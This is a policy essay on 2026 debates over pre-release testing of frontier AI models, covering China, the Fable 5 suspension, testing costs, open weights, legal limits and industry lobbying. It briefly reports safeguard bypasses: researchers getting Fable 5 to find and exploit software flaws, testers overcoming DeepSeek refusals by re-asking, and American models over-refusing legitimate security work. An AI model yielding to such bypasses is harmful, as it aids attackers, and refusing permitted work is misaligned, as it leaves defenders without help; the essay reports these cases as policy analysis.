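Delaying American releases can also slow Chinese developers, who learn a lot from American models. One way is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Followers also benefit from knowing that something can be done. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information.

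According to ChinaTalk, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, but their actual lead is about half that. ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the research group IFP that distillation accounts for about 6.5 months of China's catching up. If American companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so ChinaTalk concludes that the lead might hardly change.

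The evidence for that estimate is thin, as ChinaTalk partly admits. IFP had to project from the past relationship between computing power and ability, and from a few experiments such as those on DeepSeek's R1 model. American companies are also starting to block distillation without delaying releases. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the protections hold, China will probably fall further behind anyway, and delaying a release will deprive it of less. By late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months.

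A technical lead doesn't protect sales, though, because customers can buy a Chinese model or download one for free while Heron waits for its review. A US rule could require Chinese models to pass the same test before companies sell them in America, but it would be hard to enforce for models whose weights anyone can download from abroad.

Chinese developers already need government clearance before they launch a public chatbot, so American companies wouldn't be the only ones facing a check. The Chinese requirement weakens the argument from competition with China only a little, because a Chinese company can keep developing stronger models while it waits for clearance. An American company could do the same if testing were required only before public release.

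Many supporters of the China argument don't say how big a lead would be enough. Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and none had a clear answer. She thinks they implicitly assume that a bigger lead is always better. If no lead is ever big enough, the argument rules out even a one-day review of a very dangerous model. Anyone who wants to use it to choose between a 30-day and a 90-day review has to say how much of the lead is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk. Qian also argues that many supposed Chinese advantages matter less than people think. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks.

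### Sudden orders and predictable rules

The American government interrupted access to leading models in 2026 without any testing law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department didn't fully lift the order for another 18 days. TechCentral traces the order to Amazon researchers who had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said they did this simply by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The Washington Post reported that officials' concerns about hackers also delayed the public release of the latest American models by several weeks.

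Five Democratic senators used these events to criticise the administration over competition with China. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly argue in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), dated 3 August, that customers may choose Chinese models if they can't predict whether an American one will stay available. They ask for a public framework, set out in law, for evaluating frontier models. Gillibrand said that the public and AI companies "need clear rules, not constantly changing dictates from the White House", according to Fortune (2026).

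The senators' evidence that customers switched is weak. They point out that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but share prices move for many reasons. Their reasoning about customers is more convincing. A bank can plan around a 30-day review because it happens before the bank has built anything on the model, whereas an overnight shutdown breaks products the bank already uses.

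This is a good argument for replacing sudden orders with a scheduled test, but it doesn't show that a test is better for competition than leaving companies alone. A testing law also wouldn't remove the government's export-control powers unless Congress limited them, so developers could face both the test and sudden orders.

### What testing costs, and who pays

Opponents of testing rules often say that small firms can't afford to comply. The computing needed for a test is fairly cheap. UK AISI estimates that a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten runs with either Claude model would therefore cost about $850. UK AISI ran these tests itself, so the British government presumably paid for them, not the developers. Newer models and harder networks cost more to test. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 per run on Zero Energy,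 for example, which is still very little for a frontier developer.

These figures leave out most of the cost of a serious evaluation. Experts have to design the tests and read the results, which can take months. The developer also needs staff to answer questions and prepare documents. Delay adds to the cost too, and in the invented Heron example it costs twelve times as much as the testers. A developer that wants to cut its costs should therefore push harder for testing to start earlier than for a cheaper test.

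Who pays for testing depends on the rules. The federal government funds CAISI, while Illinois will require large developers to hire their own auditors. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by the leading AI companies. It would review frontier models up to 30 days before release, with participation voluntary at first, and would exempt start-ups and academic systems, TechCentral reports. Public funding spares developers the expense but may leave the agency with too little money to test properly. If developers pay, the budget can grow with the industry, but the testers may become reluctant to upset the companies that fund them.

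According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, typical safety bills require the biggest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons, and tell the government if they can. The post describes these as "relatively cheap asks". That is reasonable for a duty to test and report, but a rule requiring approval before release could cost companies much more because it can delay the release.

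Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. That is less than 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that earns $65 billion, 1 percent for one that earns $500 million, and 25 percent for a start-up that earns $20 million. Critics say such rules protect large firms, because the same duty could ruin the start-up and barely affect the largest company. The $500 million revenue thresholds in California and Illinois largely answer this objection, because a start-up well below the threshold avoids the main duties and a company just above it can probably afford them.

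But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's model is. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because most of them give their best models away.

Thresholds based on training compute have a similar problem. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released in November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10^24, a fifth as many. Yet Kimi scores 145 on Epoch's capabilities index and GPT-4 scores 126. The EU presumes that models above 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, so its threshold covers GPT-4 but not the more capable Kimi, although the Commission can designate Kimi separately. Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold of 10^26. As developers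 learn to train capable models with less compute, a fixed threshold will miss more of them. A quick, cheap capability test could identify the small developers whose models need a full review without putting the others through one.

### Open-weight models

The open-weight developers' case concerns what happens after a bad test result more than the price of the test. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other companies and organisations published Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories say that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own or depending on one supplier. They warn that if governments restrict open models too early, a few companies will control the technology and innovation will move overseas.

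They also argue that openness helps safety, because outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop protections, while a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't see. Attackers already use advanced AI, they say, so defenders need models of comparable strength. The Hugging Face breach gives this some support. The senators write that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack, because American models refused too many of its requests.

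Google and OpenAI, despite mostly selling closed models, soon signed the letter, but Anthropic didn't, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In a published discussion, the Council on Foreign Relations interprets the letter as a warning that restrictions would let China dominate the field. Republican Senator Jim Banks wants the government to encourage American open-weight models so that the country depends less on Chinese ones, as GigaLaw's *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'* reports.

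The letter's signatories favour "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and red-teaming, with protections tied to demonstrated harms. They also admit that a developer can't control a model's weights after releasing them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. UK AISI agrees that open models are useful, and one of its research teams works with them, but it warns that the loss of control is permanent. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in UK AISI's tests, the testers got past the refusal just by asking again a few times.

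The same test can have different consequences for open and closed models. Suppose Heron can break into company networks. If Heron is closed, its developer can add filters, watch for misuse and perhaps release it safely. If Heron is open-weight, anyone who downloads it can remove the protections, so testing those protections reveals little about how people will use it. The developer would have to keep the weights private or train a version without the dangerous ability. A rule against releasing any model with that ability would apply equally to both developers, but only the closed one could use filters to fix the problem. Open-weight developers are right that this would favour closed models, but critics are right that the difference comes from the technology and that a legislator can't remove it by exempting open models.

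A rule could take account of the models people can already download. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17. If an open-weight Heron averaged 12, blocking it would do little to hinder attackers, who could use K3 instead. If it averaged 28, its release would give them capabilities they didn't already have. Regulators would have to watch for a series of small improvements, since each release would raise the baseline for the next and might not look dangerous by itself.

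If a new open-weight model is far ahead of the others, its developer could also hold back the weights temporarily. Security teams would get the model first, and the developer would publish the weights after they had fixed the flaws the model found. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. A hold would delay open research by months without banning it, but it would do little good if a foreign developer published an equally capable model during that time. Some flaws, especially in old hospital or factory equipment, could also take years to fix.

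Governments can test open-weight models quickly when they have access. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment on 23 July. They had run only a limited set of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they had no power to stop the release. But a week was enough to establish that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

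## The arguments from government power and legal limits

UK AISI and CAISI could test Kimi K3, but they couldn't stop Moonshot from releasing it. Many opponents of mandatory testing don't want any government to have the power to block a release. They fear that a power to test will grow into a power to license, and that officials will use it against companies they dislike.

The argument rests on several predictions. Developers will first share their models voluntarily, until officials come to expect it and refusing becomes risky. A later government will then make the review compulsory. Officials will approve the models of friendly companies and find fault with those of critics. Each prediction needs its own evidence, since officials could abuse a review that stayed voluntary or run a compulsory one fairly.

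### How a voluntary test could become a licence

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the federal scheme a licensing system in disguise. He dislikes formal approval too, because companies might capture the agency in charge or politicians might use it to punish firms. But he thinks the informal version may be worse, because a company in private talks with the White House has no published decision to challenge, whereas the FDA has to give technical grounds tied to specific risks.

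The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is good evidence that officials already expect to be consulted. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June 2026. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI launched the model publicly in July, after the administration had given what Axios called a green light. No statute required any of this. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches much the same conclusion as Cato.

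It is harder to predict whether a later government would make the review compulsory. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* quotes the June order's clause ruling out licensing. That clause limits what officials can do under the order, but it doesn't remove their powers under other laws, and any later president can rewrite it. Presidents can also loosen the rules, as Trump did when he repealed Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. A president who wanted to compel developers would still need a law that lets the government punish them for refusing.

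In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, published on 26 May, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) accepted that a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one, a worry David Sacks had raised with Trump that month. They still thought the order was worth signing. Without a settled process, they argued, officials would get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case, and a White House under pressure after a serious attack would improvise and probably overreach. The government forced Anthropic's newest models offline 17 days after the paper was published.

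Critics fear favouritism because the power to approve models gives officials leverage over developers. The James Madison Institute argues that if a developer needs only government approval to start earning revenue, officials can demand concessions in return. The first might serve the public, but later ones could restrict a model's output. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. Center for Data Innovation (2026) draws a comparison with an existing rule that requires former national security officials to submit their books for government review before publication. Even that narrow rule has led to years of disputes over delays and cuts.

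### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a smaller group with some safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get around Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at launch that narrower ways around the safeguards would still exist, and it planned to use monitoring to catch people exploiting them.

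Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, soon found one. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, Tom's Hardware reports.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious the weakness was. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said it could help someone get a cyber weapon working. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told the Wall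 Street Journal that information of this kind helps defenders far more than attackers.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Those barred included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply and that the letter didn't mention cybersecurity. The worldwide shutdown that followed was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

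The company then negotiated to restore access to its models. Tom Brown, one of its founders, met Lutnick and other senior officials, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 June the department let a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

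According to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks, more than 99 percent of the time, the technique Amazon found, and CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted.

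Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That sounds much like licensing, which an order had disclaimed less than a month earlier. The promise about future models may matter most, because it could affect every later Anthropic release. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the 26 June letter mentioned "protocols and standards and releases" without explaining them.

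### Was Anthropic singled out?

There are reasons for suspicion. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, designated the company a "supply chain risk". CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, sees a pattern of the administration increasing the pressure each time Anthropic says no. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. In July a British agency said that OpenAI's latest model probably had similar weaknesses, according to a Fortune headline. OpenAI had been asked to slow its launch but had not faced export controls.

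Other facts suggest that the security concern was real. The complaint came from a company that profits when Anthropic does well. Officials reportedly asked for a fix before using the law, and they restored the models within three weeks. The Center for American Progress, which deeply distrusts the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

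The evidence isn't enough to determine the motive. If the government had published a standard, outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 failed it and whether OpenAI's model passed. Another Cato article, *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026), similarly argues that like cases should be treated alike, so if other models had the same abilities, their developers should have received letters too. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

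### Does the case count against testing rules?

Londoño concludes that companies that refuse these "pseudo-voluntary" tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable 5 case is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic had let the government test the model before launch. If Sacks is right, the government acted because Anthropic refused to withdraw the model. Londoño also blames the evaluation process under the June order, but the administration didn't finalise that framework until August. The directive followed a private company's report and relied on a power that has nothing to do with testing.

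So the case counts mainly against blocking models without rules. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, draws that lesson in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, an interview with Nolan (2026). He thinks the government was right to act on an urgent warning and that frontier models need assessment before release. But he complains that businesses can't plan because the United States has "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and that export control was the only tool officials had. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants the government to be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but under clear rules and without favouritism.

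Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding, but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had just lost two products, so it had an interest in saying that the process behind the directive was unfair. But Dario Amodei had proposed a blocking power days earlier. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes him as saying the power should cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted officials to rely on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism.

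Part of Cato's objection still holds. Anthropic cooperated with government testers for weeks, but the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch. A testing law would leave developers at the same risk unless it defined what protection they get from passing.

The standard for a recall matters just as much. Anthropic argues that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify one, no frontier developer could release anything. UK AISI's record supports this, because its testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined. If every model fails the standard, officials can choose which developers to punish.

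### Criteria, deadlines, reasons and appeal

Supporters of testing rules reply that a law can limit how officials use their power. Londoño asks for much the same protections, although he would prefer to have no approval system at all. The table compares these protections with what happened to Fable 5.

| Protection | What it makes harder | Fable 5 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for every developer | Blocking one company's model and allowing a similar one | The government published none |
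| A deadline, after which the developer may release | Holding a model back to extract concessions | The licence requirement ran "until further notice" |
| Written reasons | Hiding a grudge behind a vague security concern | The letter gave no specific reason |
| Appeal to a court or independent panel | Acting on weak evidence | Anthropic negotiated in private |

Suppose a law requires certain safeguards for any model able to take over a company network without help, and gives the government 30 days to check for them. The chief executive of the company developing one such model, Heron, criticises the president, and an official wants to punish her. Without the law, he could delay Heron's release for as long as he liked, but now he needs a failed test that would convince a judge to hold it back for more than 30 days. This is a big improvement but not complete protection, because he can still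 use all 30 days, send pointless questions and examine Heron more harshly than a rival's model.

Each protection has a drawback. If the government published a test in full, developers could train a model to pass it, and details of a weak safeguard would help attackers. A law could avoid much of this risk by making public the abilities that count as dangerous and the consequences of having them, while keeping the test questions secret from everyone except a judge. A deadline can also allow a dangerous model to be released if the agency is short of staff.

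Appeals have to be fast because the best model usually holds its lead for only about seven weeks. A developer that had to keep its model off the market during the appeal would gain little by winning after six months. If the model stayed on sale, though, the public would bear the risk in the meantime. One compromise is to let officials block a model for a few days in an emergency and require a judge's approval to extend the block. Some pending bills contain emergency powers. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override to be available whichever law the government uses. Otherwise, officials could avoid a strict testing law by sending another export-control letter.

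### What existing American law allows

No federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so a president who wanted such a rule would have to base it on existing laws. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that a full system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation, though existing laws could authorize parts of such a system.

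The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and collect information about industry. Biden's 2023 order used it to make developers of especially large models tell the government about their training and the results of their safety tests, as Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) explains. A power to require reports is much weaker than a power to forbid sales. The Act's powers also depend on its definition of "national defense", which the Mercatus Center quotes. Because this broad definition includes homeland security, a test of whether a model could help attack power grids fits it much better than a general test of a chatbot's safety. Even the reporting requirement was controversial. The Washington Times (2024) described a House committee as divided over whether Biden's order was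 an illegal abuse of power. Trump repealed the order before the dispute was settled.

Export-control law comes closer to giving the government a blocking power. The Commerce Department can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has done this fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment going to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

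It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or source code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology isn't a release of it. The department could reply that distillation makes access to a model almost as useful to a rival as a release. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

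Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might count as technology. This argument would justify controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. Rozenshtein calls the government's legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein says it did so because these controls hadn't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online.

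The letter also went much further than one of the rules it cited, which covers military intelligence users from countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter barred every foreign national, even a Canadian student in Ohio. Smith told Fortune that the government really wanted to take the model away from everyone. If so, it used a law about foreigners to withdraw a product from Americans, and this worked only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. A developer that could check might respond to the same letter by cutting off foreigners and continuing to sell to Americans, including criminals. Export control is therefore a poor substitute for an approval rule, even if the courts accept it.

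The president can also restrict foreign transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Act bars controls on "informational materials", which might include what a model writes. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech made that argument in a lawsuit over the Fable directive. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide.

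### Is a model's output speech?

Even a statute would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Cato Institute argues that AI tools are themselves speech, because they represent their developers' views and choices and help users express themselves. If that is right, an approval rule may be a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts view with great suspicion. An article posted by Encode, an AI advocacy group, raises the same problem for any law that requires advance approval.

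Supporters of testing can reply that a capability test measures what a model does, such as breaking into a hospital's network, rather than the opinions it expresses. A law can require safeguards against such actions whatever the model's politics. This argument works less well for a model that explains how to make a weapon, because an explanation is speech. It fails for a test like China's, which checks whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable. Cato suggests limiting testing standards to a short list of catastrophic harms and keeping them otherwise content-neutral.

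The courts haven't settled the question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she wasn't prepared at that stage to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech. Neither case was about safety testing, and model weights differ from both source code and a chatbot's replies.

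Companies can also object that a duty to report test results forces them to speak. Since *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court has given governments more room to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product or service, such as "The model broke into the test network in 3 of 10 attempts." But in 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that a duty to explain which risks it considers acceptable is similar. A duty to report test results should therefore be easier to defend than a duty to report a company's judgements.

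The First Amendment also limits government retaliation. The EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that the Pentagon's sanctions punished Anthropic for publicly refusing its demands, which would be unconstitutional whether or not a model's output is speech. A court issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions, though the administration kept fighting the case. The injunction isn't a final ruling, but it shows that a company can get help from a judge when officials leave evidence of their motive.

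Even if courts treated the release of a model as speech, a licensing law might survive with the right procedures. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court said that the censor had to go to court quickly and prove its case, and that the court had to decide promptly. An AI approval law with a short deadline and quick access to a judge would have a much better chance than one that let an agency delay a release indefinitely.

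## Who lobbies, through which channels and with what effect

Companies put these arguments about delay, China and government power to officials by hiring lobbyists, working through trade associations, answering official consultations, speaking to politicians directly, recruiting people from government and spending money on elections. They don't all want the same rules. In the 2026 midterm elections Anthropic paid to support candidates who favour stricter rules, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, paid to support candidates who favour lighter ones.

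Much of this lobbying happens in private, so researchers have to ask people who see it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks. Wei and colleagues didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

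In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials think about. One example is telling officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China. Experts named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews; influence over academics in ten; and withholding or selectively releasing information in nine. They named donations as an important channel in only four, but the interviews took place before the AI industry set up its large election funds.

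### Lobbyists and trade associations

American companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spend and on which subjects. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount on lobbying between July and September 2026 (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Meta still spent more than any other big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). The 2025 figures below come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. The 2026 figures for Google and Microsoft come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

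| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Latest 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.9 million (third quarter) |
| Google | $3.6 million | $3.57 million (second quarter) |
| Microsoft | $2 million | $2.69 million (second quarter) |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $2.15 million (third quarter) |
| Anthropic | Just over $1 million | $2.11 million (third quarter) |
| OpenAI | Under $1 million | $1.53 million (third quarter) |

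The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put third-quarter lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at $7.5 million, but their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

These totals cover everything the companies lobby on, including testing, copyright, child safety and electricity for data centres. OpenAI's latest filing lists cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and oversight of AI safety. Rules on releasing new models were one of the industry's main concerns in the first half of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com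 lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a subject doesn't reveal which side a company took. Anthropic spends some of its money lobbying for safety standards, so the totals don't show how much was spent against testing.

These sums are small compared with what a rule could cost a developer. In the invented Heron example, a 30-day delay costs the developer $60 million. If the developer spent as much on lobbying as Anthropic did last quarter, it would save money on average by raising its chance of avoiding that delay by 4 percentage points. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

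Companies also lobby through trade associations. Eleven technology companies and their associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that the associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Larger members may have more say over an association's position, yet lawmakers can mistake that position for the view of the whole industry. A company can also sound friendly to regulation while its association lobbies against a bill. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

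### Consultation replies

When a federal agency writes a regulation, it usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them. Anyone can comment, but large companies can afford to send long technical submissions, and critics worry that these overwhelm the agency's staff.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this worry using comments from 40 federal consultations about AI. They collected 13,698 comments, removed very short ones and mass-produced copies, and examined the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone.

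The study measured only what commenters sent, so it doesn't show how regulators responded. Tran and colleagues review earlier research which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies may cite comments partly to protect themselves in court.

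Consultations have probably mattered less for testing than for other AI policy, because presidents can issue executive orders and Congress can pass bills without holding them. But companies also use consultations to propose broad plans, as OpenAI did in March 2025 when it answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy.

### Calls, meetings and jobs

Executives who can reach the president can lobby him directly instead of submitting a written comment. David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called President Trump just before he put off signing the testing order in May 2026. Quarterly lobbying reports list the agencies a company contacted but not each call or meeting, so the public learns of such conversations mainly from the press.

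Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also built a close relationship with Trump. He lobbied for months to sell advanced chips to China, and in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers there, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The decision did not concern testing, but it shows how much can depend on a personal relationship.

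Less powerful people get meetings too. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that politicians feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Another said that some officials enjoy being close to "the cool tech CEO". In 2023, 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry.

People also move between companies and government, taking their contacts with them. Sacks went from venture capital to the White House and back, and kept attending official briefings after he left. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. In France, the former minister Cédric O co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. OpenAI has hired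 a former Trump adviser to run its global energy policy, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much this matters. Some said it wasn't yet a major problem, while others expected it to grow once AI rules were in force, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. Governments also benefit from these moves. CAISI and the EU AI Office need people who know how developers build and test models, and many of those people work for the developers. A ban on hiring them would make it harder for an agency to tell when a company's technical objection is wrong.

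### Election spending

Two networks of AI donors opposed each other in the 2026 midterms. Both use super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light national regulation. It has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS) describes a third arm, a nonprofit that can run advertisements without naming its donors. The other network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight.

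The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The amounts raised come from Federal Election Commission records in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half |
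| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, by Public First Action |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Public First spent more than the other network, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safeguards, complained to reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Other technology donors spent much more than either network. Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election, though he wasn't campaigning mainly about AI. Meta has set up its own committees for state elections, but the table doesn't include their spending because they largely report to state authorities.

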